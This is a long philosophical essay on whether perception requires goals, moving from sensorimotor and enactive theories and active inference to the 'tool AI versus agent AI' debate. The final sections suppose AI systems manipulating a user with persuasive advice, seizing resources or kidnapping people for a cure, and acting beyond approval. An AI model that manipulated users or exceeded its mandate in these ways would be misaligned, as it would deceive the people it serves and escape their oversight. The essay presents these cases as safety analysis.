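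If O'Regan and Noë are right, perceivers need know-how, but a system can have know-how without motivation. Noë says his theory doesn't claim that perception is for guiding action. Suppose a motor turns a camera at random, and a program learns to predict how each turn will change the image. The program acquires sensorimotor knowledge without pursuing any goal. Noë might refuse to call it a perceiver, since he thinks perceiving also requires thought, but his argument from movement doesn't rule it out as one.

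Other philosophers in this tradition, who call themselves enactivists, do bring in goals. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from the fact that a living thing must keep itself going. They describe a habit as guiding the behaviour that in turn strengthens it. A single habit, they say, is more like a parasite than a subject, but a web of habits that depend on one another can do well or badly as a whole, and goals arise within this web. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when the system starts it in relation to a goal, adjusts it if something gets in the way, and recognises success, persists or gives up coherently. This is a plausible account of how animals come to have goals. But single habits can exist before there is any web, so the account also seems to allow some sensorimotor skill without an agent.

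### Causes, paralysis and patient D.F.

Ned Block objects that Noë confuses causes with constituents. Action affects what people experience, and practice in moving may be needed to develop normal sight, but that doesn't make action or skill *part of* an experience. The state of the brain at the time might be enough to produce it. Noë himself illustrates the opposing view with a photographer, who has to carry the camera into position, although the carrying is no part of the photograph. He thinks the prism spectacles show that vision is different, because sight failed while the stimulation remained normal. But Block can reply that sight failed because the spectacles disrupted the brain's processing. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between the two views.

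Kenneth Aizawa objects that people who are awake but completely paralysed by muscle-blocking drugs still hear and feel what is going on around them. Noë answers the general worry about paralysis by saying that paralysed people keep their *understanding* of how movement would change what they sense. He adds that sight would fail if the eyes stopped moving, since images that experimenters hold still on the retina fade from view. But the fading shows only that the retina needs changing input, and a moving scene can supply that to a motionless eye.

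Aizawa's cases count against the idea that perceiving requires moving at the same time. They don't show that someone who had never been able to move could perceive, because the people in these cases had all moved before. Noë asks readers to imagine a deaf and blind person who can't move and has no sense of their body's position. He suspects that if someone pressed a warm spoon against this person's thigh, the person would feel warmth but wouldn't feel it on the thigh, though nobody has observed such a case. By the same reasoning, Strawson's Weather Watchers would not see the weather unless they had some grasp of what moving would do.

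The best-known clinical evidence concerns a patient, D.F., whom the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied after carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her ventral stream. When she reached for blocks of different widths, she opened her finger and thumb by the right amount well before her hand arrived. But when Milner and Goodale's team asked her to show a block's width with the same finger and thumb, her answers were unrelated to the actual width. Patients with optic ataxia, caused by damage to the parietal lobe, have roughly the opposite problem. They can report where an object is and how it is tilted, but they misjudge the reach and grip when they try to pick it up. Milner and Goodale concluded that the brain has one visual system for recognition and another for controlling movement.

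If so, one can recognise things without being able to use vision to handle them, which seems to count against any theory that ties seeing to acting. Noë replies that his theory concerns how movement affects the senses, and that patients with optic ataxia may well understand those effects. Other defenders point out that the two systems are less separate than Milner and Goodale suggest, since people do sometimes use conscious vision to plan movements. Noë's reply saves his theory, but in making it he concedes that recognition doesn't depend on practical use. These cases don't show whether recognition depends on having goals, however, because the patients all had goals, and even one who fumbles for a cup still wants it.

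### World models built through interaction

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, including Cisek, extend the evolutionary argument from perception to knowledge in general in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026). In their sense, a world model represents the hidden state of the surroundings and how that state changes, both by itself and in response to action. A robot asked to pass a fragile cup carefully needs to know where the cup is, whether it is within reach and what happens to fragile things that fall. They argue that animals learn such things by interacting with the world, and that in humans language builds on what they have learned this way. For example, a child who has handled breakable things already knows much of what the word "fragile" means.

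One of their five examples from neuroscience is navigation. Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, each fire when the animal is at any of many points in a room, and these points form a hexagonal lattice. Together the cells provide a coordinate system, which the animal updates as it moves. The same circuits also represent things other than places. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a tone that changed in pitch, and released the lever at a target pitch. Cells of the kind that normally mark locations fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, and brain scans showed a grid-like signal when they drew inferences about the characters.

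So a system that evolved for navigation can work in someone lying still in a scanner. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this as the reuse of machinery "detached" from action, which fits Millikan's view that detachment comes late. They also report that grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating, and that movement then calibrates it. The individual animal evidently doesn't have to build the whole framework through its own actions.

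Another example is how the brain anticipates the body's needs and acts before they become urgent, through responses ranging from sweating to buying an umbrella. To do this, it has to infer states such as hunger or cold from signals inside the body. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, this system also judges whether events are good or bad for the organism, so living things have needs and goals from the outset. That is a strong reason to think that goals guide what animals learn, but it gives much less reason to think that a map of a room, once learned, needs hunger to represent the room. Their description of the worm *C. elegans* shows that control can also exist with very little perception. The worm has fewer than 400 neurons, and even when researchers hold it still, its neural activity cycles through the patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. It seems to have a model of its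 own movements but hardly any model of the outside world.

Pezzulo and colleagues claim that current AI reverses the biological order. Developers of robots often start with a language model trained on text, then add images and actions, using data that people have selected. The system interacts with the world only afterwards, and for a much shorter time. This is a fair description of how the two develop, but it doesn't establish that the order matters. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open whether the biological features are essential or incidental, and they allow that passive and active learning might converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space.

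### Language as something people do together

Babies take turns and recognise intentions before they can talk, and some enactivists see these abilities as more than a preparation for language. In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher treat language as a form of joint activity. They start from the idea that interactions can develop in ways that none of the participants intend. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side, although neither wants to. People have to deal with such tensions together, and on this account language develops from how they do so. An utterance is a move that changes what the participants are doing. Di Paolo and his colleagues call this activity "languaging". Words and grammar are relatively stable patterns within it, and speakers are living bodies with something at stake in how it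 goes.

On this view, Chomsky's separation of competence from performance makes little sense, because no complete body of knowledge exists apart from its use. The view also allows goals to depend on language. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin draw on it to explain how people pursue distant aims, such as saving for a house. They argue that people take up such intentions through the practice of talking about what they will do, rather than storing them as items in the head. If they are right, a creature without language could want food now but could hardly pursue such distant aims.

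Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply the enactive account to language models in "Large models of what?" (2024). They argue that enthusiasts wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. They also argue that the models lack the embodiment, participation, and precariousness of human language, where precariousness means that speakers can lose something. Their main example is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people invent to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". These speakers change the language because they want to say something that moderation would block. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models are not linguistic agents in the way humans are, and could not become so in their present form.

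That conclusion may well be correct, but it concerns agency. A base model has nothing to lose, yet it can use "unalive" correctly once the word has appeared in enough text. Birhane and McGann could answer that this is not language in the full sense, but the disagreement would then be partly about what counts as language. The question is harder to settle by definition when the reader is human. A historian who reads a stranger's letter from 1790 took no part in the correspondence and may not care how it turned out, but she understands the letter. An enactivist would say she can understand it only because she learned to speak among people she did things with.

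## Predictive processing and active inference: where the goals enter the equations

Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive by predicting their input and correcting the errors. Its equations let us look for the term that contains the goals, whereas defenders of the modular and action-oriented views argue mostly in words about whether goals belong inside perception. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues extended the theory to action and called the result active inference. On their account, organisms also act to make their input match what they predict or prefer.

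### Correcting a prediction

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes the mechanism as a cycle. Higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower areas, which send back the mismatch, or prediction error. The higher areas then revise their hypothesis and send down a new prediction, until little error remains.

The size of each revision depends on *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or a signal. Suppose a driver in fog expects the car ahead to be 40 metres away, but it looks 60 metres away. If she gives both equal weight, she moves her estimate halfway, to 50. If the fog makes the visual signal a quarter as precise as her expectation, she moves it a fifth of the way, to 44.

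Bayes' rule is the ideal way to make such corrections. Take a forager who thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a distant bush has berries. She then sees a flash of red, which appears at 80 percent of bushes with berries and 20 percent of bushes without. The probability of berries is now (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. This calculation doesn't include how much she likes berries, so someone who is allergic to them should also arrive at 0.8.

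With a real scene, Bayes' rule would require adding up an enormous number of possible causes. According to the theory, the brain instead keeps an approximate estimate and improves it by lowering a quantity called variational free energy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* writes this as:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state of the world (berries or no berries) and o is the observation (red). The system's current estimate of s is q(s), and p(s | o) is the true posterior given by Bayes' rule. D measures the gap between the two. It is the average of ln(q/p), weighted by q, and is zero when they match. The last term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is larger for less probable observations.

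If the forager sees red but leaves her estimate at 0.5, the gap is 0.22. Red had a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69, and the free energy is about 0.92. Moving her estimate to 0.8 closes the gap and lowers the free energy to 0.69. Changing her estimate again can't lower it further, because the rest depends on what she observed. She can calculate the free energy without knowing the true posterior in advance, using her prior, her estimate and the reliability of the cue.

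### Choosing what to do

Variational free energy concerns an observation that has already arrived. To choose between actions, a system has to assess observations that it hasn't made yet, and for this active inference uses a second quantity, *expected* free energy. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) breaks it down into risk and ambiguity. With preferences over observations, the score for a course of action is:

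G = D[expected observations ‖ preferred observations] + ambiguity

*Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes the first term, risk, as the divergence between the outcomes the system anticipates and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the system knew their causes. The system favours the course of action with the lowest total.

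The preferred observations take the form of probabilities, which make up the *preference distribution*. Preferring food "at 0.9" means that the distribution gives 0.9 to observing food and 0.1 to observing none. Suppose a system can stay in a dark room, where it will certainly find no food, or go foraging, which turns up food half the time. It always recognises food when it finds some, so ambiguity is zero. If it prefers food at 0.9, the risk of staying is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. The risk of foraging is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, so it forages. Different preferences give different scores:

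| Preference for food | Score for staying | Score for foraging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.51 | Forage |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | Forage |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | Stay |

The system's beliefs are the same in every row. It always expects no food in the room and food on half its trips, and it would still assign a 0.8 probability to berries after seeing a flash of red. Only the preference distribution changes, so the motivation is in that distribution. An engineer could delete it, along with the machinery that scores actions, and the system would still interpret its input.

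In the middle row, the system forages even though its preferences give equal probability to food and no food, because a trip that could go either way is informative and information lowers G. When the system prefers food at 0.9, the outcomes of foraging carry an average penalty of 1.20, and the information gained takes off 0.69, leaving 0.51. Because of this bonus, the system stays in the room only if its preference for food is below 0.2. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives a version of the formula that also subtracts a term for novelty, which rewards learning how the world works as well as what state it is in.

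"Without preferences" can therefore mean two things. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), if preferences are ignored, decisions maximise expected information gain. Such a system would leave the room just to gain information. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) instead treats a system with no preferences about something as preferring whatever it predicts will happen. Risk is then zero for both actions in the example, and the system has no basis for choosing between them.

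A system can draw conclusions from the data it is given without having any goals, but it needs some preference to choose which data to gather. That preference could be curiosity, but a system that acts in order to learn is still goal-directed, because it selects actions for their expected outcomes. Some systems get data without choosing it, such as a camera on a randomly turning motor, or a language model whose developers select its training texts according to their own preferences. These systems have no preferences about data themselves.

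### The dark-room problem

Before Friston and his colleagues introduced expected free energy in 2015, the theory's main principle was that agents minimise prediction error. Critics asked why an agent that did this would ever leave a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens. The mathematician David Mumford had already remarked in 1992 that a cortex striving for perfect prediction was seeking something like nirvana, though he didn't mean this as an objection.

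*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presented the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston's side usually answers that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that evolution and experience have given agents prior beliefs that make some states surprising, such as being dehydrated. Most agents would find it highly surprising to be locked in a dark room, although *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not.

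In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone argued that this answer may explain too much. Hunger alone doesn't explain why people leave a dark room, since someone lying there can predict it perfectly well. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's example of such a prediction, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If people leave because they predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, then presumably they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, to which Noam Chomsky replied that reinforcement in this sense explains nothing.

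The table illustrates their point. According to the equation, leaving the room is the better choice in two rows and staying is better in the third, so the equation can't explain why people leave without the preferences. If researchers infer those preferences from the behaviour they want to explain, the explanation is circular. It is better to base them on something independent of that behaviour, such as the blood sugar level an animal needs to survive.

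In *Curious Inferences*, one of two replies in the same journal, Seth, Millidge and colleagues appealed to information gain. Leaving the room increases prediction error now but reduces uncertainty, which allows better predictions later. They conceded that this would perhaps not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, pointed out that people replay favourite songs they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take the trip she has always dreamed of. She has little time left to use better predictions. These are good counterexamples to the claim that curiosity is the only motive. They don't count against expected free energy itself, because its risk term can include a preference for music or travel, but then that preference explains the behaviour.

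### Desires as stubborn predictions

*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, gives the other reply, which does without separate preferences. On their account, the brain makes optimistic predictions, for example that its glucose level will be adequate even during a famine. It holds some of these with such high precision that contrary evidence can't revise them, so it can remove the error only by making the prediction true, in this case by eating. Movement works in a similar way. The brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes raise the arm to match.

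According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Whether a state is more like a belief or more like a goal depends on its precision, which can change. They give the example of a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't that good at maths and revises her self-image, so that something like a goal becomes something like a belief. Such states are more or less the "besires" that some philosophers believe in, with precision setting their direction of fit.

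If preferences are priors inside the perceptual model, they can bias perception. Suppose the forager's 0.9 preference for food also served as her prior that the bush has berries. If she then saw no red, she would put the probability of berries at (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69, whereas a neutral prior of 0.5 would have given 0.2. She would go to the bush because she had overestimated the chance of berries. The experiments on wishful seeing gave little convincing evidence of distortions like this, though a defender of active inference could reply that the stubborn predictions mainly concern the body rather than external objects.

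Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't both record where someone's hand is now and express the wish for it to be round a mug. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to the prediction that drives the movement means giving less to the evidence that would correct it. The brain would have to stop perceiving its own movement until the movement was complete. But people who are knocked off course while reaching for an object can see the error and correct it on the way. *Active inference and speech motor control* discusses the same difficulty for speech, which people also monitor as they produce it. Yon and colleagues add that some people with addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, which is hard to explain if one state is both the expectation and the desire.

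On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises two related problems for the idea that he reaches for a slice of pizza because he in effect hallucinates that he is already doing so. Something must explain why his hallucinations are mostly of pleasant and useful things, and he needs to keep track of both where his hand really is and where it should go. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, calls it absurd to suppose that we move towards a goal because we hallucinate it.

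Klein thinks the dark-room problem is serious, and that the solutions proposed within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In one part of his argument, as Sun and Firestone report it, a thirsty person who predicts that she is drinking can remove the error by drinking, or by no longer predicting that she will drink. The second is often easier. To rule it out, the brain would need an unrevisable prediction such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty". But people stop drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. These exceptions can't all be built in from birth, since nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and an unrevisable prediction can't acquire them later.

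Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily become more precise than her bodily ones. This describes the change that has to happen but doesn't explain what causes it. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum warn that if the agent adjusts the precisions as she sees fit, the account tacitly relies on desire.

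Pessimistic predictions are at least as awkward. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may leave most of her cash at home. If predictions fulfil themselves, hers should make her drink more, and friends who hear it should encourage her. Sun and Firestone also argue that calling a prediction "optimistic" presupposes a desire, since a day of solitary meditation is a good outcome for a hermit and a bad one for most other people. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, avoid the word with their "first priors", talking only about which predictions have priority. But this doesn't explain why those predictions have priority.

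### Beliefs in one matrix, preferences in another

Junker and colleagues argue that both critics and defenders of predictive processing have treated two theories as one. One is the optimistic version, and the other, which they call preference predictive processing, uses expected free energy and keeps beliefs and preferences separate. In standard computer models of this second kind, matrix A contains the probability of each observation given the state of the world, matrix B contains the probability of moving from one state to another under each course of action, and matrix C contains the preferred observations.

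They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue and updates matrix A, but matrix C doesn't change. The agent now fully expects blue and still prefers red. Friston and his colleagues often describe the contents of matrix C as "prior beliefs". Junker and colleagues reply that in this literature a "belief" is just a probability distribution, and that its role in the system determines whether it has the direction of fit of a belief or a desire. The contents of matrix C guide action and don't change when the agent learns that the world doesn't match them, so they function as desires.

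The separation depends on how the preferences change over time. In simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues, an agent learned its preferences by the same Bayesian updating as its beliefs, and came to prefer whatever it had observed most often. Where obstacles were more common than the goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of his life. If both matrices learn from the same evidence by the same rule, expecting and wanting end up the same, even though they are stored separately.

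A more technical difficulty comes from *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), which tries to derive the several formulas researchers use for expected free energy from a single definition. In one of its two settings, the agent can't have arbitrary preferences over observations, because only some are compatible with its model of how states produce observations. Presumably, the model has to be able to generate the preferred pattern of observations. If a cue is never more than 80 percent reliable, for example, no mixture of states would make it appear 90 percent of the time. That would limit which preferences can go with which beliefs, but it doesn't make preferences necessary for perception.

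The version that separates desires from expectations also explains more behaviour, since it allows people to want what they don't expect, and vice versa. Even the optimistic version, which treats goals as predictions with very high precision, doesn't imply that perception needs goals. If the precision were lowered enough, evidence would always override those predictions, and the system would revise its estimates without ever acting to make them true.

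Friston's broader free energy principle says that any system that persists will appear to model its surroundings and minimise free energy. Yon and colleagues note that this covers brains, bacteria and birch trees. Some supporters conclude that goals and rewards don't really exist, while others read the principle as a way of describing systems, whatever mechanisms they contain. Klein thinks the principle might avoid the dark-room problem only as a highly idealised model. On any of these readings, it is too general to settle whether perception requires goals, because a description that also fits a birch tree can't identify what a seeing animal has and an image classifier lacks.

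### Language models as passive or unusual agents

*Generating meaning* (2024), by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Clark and Friston, applies active inference to generative AI. It accepts that brains and language models both use generative models, which predict or simulate their input. But an organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions, because the organism's life depends on them. The organism can also test its model by changing the world and seeing what happens. The paper treats this as essential to genuine understanding, and contrasts it with the passive way generative AI learns.

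These are two different advantages. Intervening helps a system learn about causes, because someone who only watches may not be able to tell whether switches turn on lights or people just press switches when lights are about to come on. But a system could learn this by pressing switches at random, with no stake in the result. The other advantage, which Pezzulo and colleagues call a "sense of mattering", comes from having needs and does involve goals. Whether understanding requires a sense of mattering depends partly on what *genuine* understanding means, but the forager's calculation shows that interpreting a cue doesn't require it.

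In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that the contrast might mostly disappear. They treat training as the language model's perception, with text as its sensory input. To show how unusual this input is, they ask readers to imagine overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers, in other years and places. Someone who hears "And she drew her sword and exclaimed 'Heretics must die!'" can't tell whether it comes from an account of medieval life, a fantasy story or a person playing a video game. A brain with only this input would find imaginary worlds as real as current affairs, which is how they explain some of the false statements that models make.

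Kulveit and colleagues also argue that language models can act. The models' outputs end up on web pages, in other software, in plans that users carry out and in how people think. In 2023, models mostly lacked a way to perceive these effects, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what a model had done after its release affected the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop between action and perception to close as developers trained models on web pages containing earlier outputs, then on conversations with users, and perhaps eventually on a continuous stream of responses. A model that searches the web, or runs code and reads the error message, already has a minimal loop within a single task.

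They predict that closing the loop would make models more self-aware. They compare such a model to a person whose only input is a feed from dozens of security cameras. Knowing her hair colour would help her find herself on the screens, but waving a hand would work better. They also predict that the models would learn to change the world to match their predictions. The objective of minimising prediction error would be enough to cause this, even if developers did not try to make the models agents.

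The prediction about self-awareness is more plausible, because seeing the effects of one's actions is informative whether or not one wants anything. The other prediction depends on which version of active inference fits language models. A base model's training penalty has the same form as the surprise term in the formula for free energy, but training uses no preference distribution and doesn't score possible outputs by the observations they would lead to. In the preference version, a base model therefore does the perceiving half of active inference but not the half that selects actions. The optimistic version needs no preference distribution, but it needs predictions that resist the evidence, whereas training revises the model's predictions to fit the text. Feeding a model's outputs back into its training lets them affect later data, but choosing outputs *because of* that effect would take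 a further step.

In 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still described the training of AI systems, including those that control robots, as largely passive. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes adding what this training lacks by making the minimisation of expected free energy an artificial agent's own norm, so that its surroundings would mean something to it. The paper considers the objection that such a machine might only model an autonomous agent without being one.

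## Tool AI and agent AI: the same dispute about machines

In active inference, an engineer who wants a system without goals can delete the preference distribution. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed removing less. His system would still work out which action best serves a given purpose, but it would have no instruction to carry that action out. The proposal appeared in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his critique of an organisation that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals.

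Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of that part of the critique, describes how the program considers several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky thought that a tool differed from an agent in a single step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool displays A in a form people can understand, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Since the tool has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that it wants something, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

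He thought that nearly all software could run this way. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before executing any of them. If so, programmers who can separate these steps can always leave out the execution.

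### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike internally than in their outward behavior. Both would need to model the world, work out what the user wants and find good plans, and each of these tasks could go wrong.

Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops through every possible action and keeps the one with the highest score. Even a route planner can't do that, because there are far too many routes. Yudkowsky would have started with a standard method called A*, which in its weighted form gives each junction the score

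f = g + w × h

Here g is the length of the route so far, and h is an estimate of the remaining distance that never exceeds the true distance. The program keeps extending the route from the junction with the lowest score. If w is 1, it finds the shortest route. A higher w usually makes the program faster, but at 1.5 the route may be up to 50 percent longer than the shortest one.

Harder problems need more than a good formula. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write programs. The plan it returned would depend both on what the user had asked for and on which solutions its methods could easily reach.

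A bad plan is less dangerous displayed on a screen than carried out, provided that someone recognises it as bad, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would. If a machine predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will even fold as predicted. They could make and test the protein, but that would reveal only the effects they thought to test for.

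Asking for plans that people can understand creates another problem, because the machine has to choose what to tell them. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. Every plan has too many effects to list, so the machine would mention the music only if it could tell that people care about it. He suggested that human brains may also reason about consequences when people talk, even if talking doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. But a machine can represent what people care about without caring about it itself.

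Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already handles these difficulties. Nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but users can find what they need to know on the map. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was misleading, because more capable programs are often much harder to explain. He cited the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The entry that won its 2007 Progress Prize blended 107 algorithms.

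In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he denied outright that a sufficiently advanced tool is the same thing as an agent, and allowed that tools might be somewhat safer. *Tools versus agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, gives one reason they might be. Armstrong imagined a superintelligent tool whose list of options is mostly ways of killing or lobotomising everyone, perhaps with no good option on it. Even that would be useful, he wrote, since its designers could correct the tool and ask again. An agent with the same faulty instructions might already have begun carrying out the first option.

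### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AI systems into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Katja Grace summarises them in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*, an *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next, and a *sovereign* acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. A *tool* is a system its designers did not intend to be goal-directed. Bostrom thought the types hardly differ in what they could ultimately achieve, since each could more or less imitate the others. For example, a genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval, and an oracle could supply blueprints for a machine that acts.

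The types mix two properties that Grace separates: how far a system acts on preferences, and how much say people have in what it does. A program that kept reading scientific papers and turning them into popular books might need no supervision and still have no goals. An oracle might be a fully goal-directed agent that can act only by giving answers.

That kind of oracle and a tool choose their answers differently. Suppose a health minister asks for a plan. Plan A would save 100 lives, but it sounds alarming, so she has only a 10 percent chance of following it. Plan B would save 40, and she has a 90 percent chance of following it. The oracle chooses its advice for the effect of giving it. Recommending A would save an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives and recommending B would save 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the oracle recommends B, and it would score even better if it could find more persuasive wording.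 The tool considers only what would happen *if* she followed each plan, so it recommends A, and more persuasive wording would not improve its score.

Grace describes this second kind of system in *Superintelligence 16* and warns that its user might still overlook a harmful detail in the plan, even though the system would have no reason to hide it. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the first system is an agent and the second is not, because only the first would change its advice if the minister became easier to persuade. This is a better way to draw Karnofsky's distinction than asking whether a program executes anything, since giving advice also affects the world.

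Bostrom's own doubt about tools was that their search for solutions might turn up one that their designers never intended. Grace notes that he seems to assume a powerful tool would work by searching through possibilities. She replies that a machine could be very useful without searching this way. It might describe the consequences of a user's plan, choosing its words for their accuracy, by transforming its input step by step, as an image classifier does.

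### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the case against agents at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and stops. His main example is translation. A translator benefits from knowing subjects such as psychology, history and chemistry, so the best translation system might know more about the world than any person. But its only task is to turn one text into another. If its developers train it for quality and efficiency, the training penalises any computation used for something else. Drexler concluded that even superhuman knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

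Drexler treated larger projects the same way. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler pointed out that medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money. Separate systems could do these jobs while patients, doctors and regulators still had a say in decisions. He did not claim that this would be safe in all circumstances. He expected that people would also want agents, that AI services could help them build dangerous ones, and that competition might favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

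He also separates learning from competence. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems, and a program trained by reinforcement learning keeps performing after the rewards stop. These examples support the claim that a competence can operate without the motivation that produced it, but they don't show that it could have arisen without any motivation.

### Gwern's economic argument

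The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already given two reasons why tools would lose out to agents, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). One is that an agent is more useful, because nobody has to carry out its recommendations. Suppose a trading program takes one second to find a good trade and a person takes 59 seconds to approve it, so they make one trade a minute. Making the program a hundred times faster would save only about one second per trade, whereas removing the person would make trading 60 times faster.

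Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2012 against Karnofsky's claim that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without waiting for approval. People notice the programs that prompt them for a decision and overlook the rest. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique said he would write a script to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

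Drexler accepted the argument for fast decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, but not for strategy. If a machine can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose among them. Even when a plan calls for an immediate response, people may have spent years deliberating over it, as with American nuclear strategy.

By late 2026, the economic forecast had largely come true. AI companies sell agents that browse the web, send emails and buy things on a user's behalf. Programmers hand over whole tasks to agents that write code, run it and correct the errors. Many of these products grew out of chatbots that at first did little except answer questions. That history supports both Karnofsky's claim that very capable systems can work as tools and Gwern's claim that they wouldn't stay tools for long. The human step is smaller but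 still there. Coding agents often ask before running a command, but users can turn many of these requests off. People still set most of the objectives, as Drexler expected, but agents haven't been widely available for long enough to test his forecast about strategy well.

The spread of agents shows that customers find them convenient, but it doesn't show that a system needs goals to be intelligent. Companies would remove a slow human step even if doing so made the system no more intelligent.

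### Gwern's cognitive argument

Gwern's other reason is that agents become *more intelligent* than tools, because choosing what to compute, what to read and which experiment to run is a kind of action. A system that learns to make these choices well will learn more from the same resources. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before his exchange with Karnofsky, writing that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", but Karnofsky had found the passage vague.

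The advantage can be very large. If one section of a 1,024-section cable is broken, a reading at the end of any section shows whether the break is before or after that point. Someone who chooses where to test can halve the possibilities each time and find the break in ten readings. If the readings come from random points instead, they must include both ends of the broken section to locate the break, which takes about 1,500 readings on average.

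Karnofsky answered part of this. His tool takes its data set as fixed, and if it needs more data, it can display what data to collect and why. An engineer could walk to each point the tool suggested and type in the reading. Together they would still need only ten readings, so the tool would keep the intelligence that comes from choosing well, but it would have to wait for the engineer ten times. Even with the engineer taking the readings, the tool would still choose tests for what they were likely to reveal, which makes it goal-directed in a narrow sense.

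Drexler's distinction between learning and competence addresses another part of the argument. Developers could gather the data beforehand and release a fixed system that never explores. This works well for translation, but less well for a task like diagnosis, where the most useful next test depends on the results so far.

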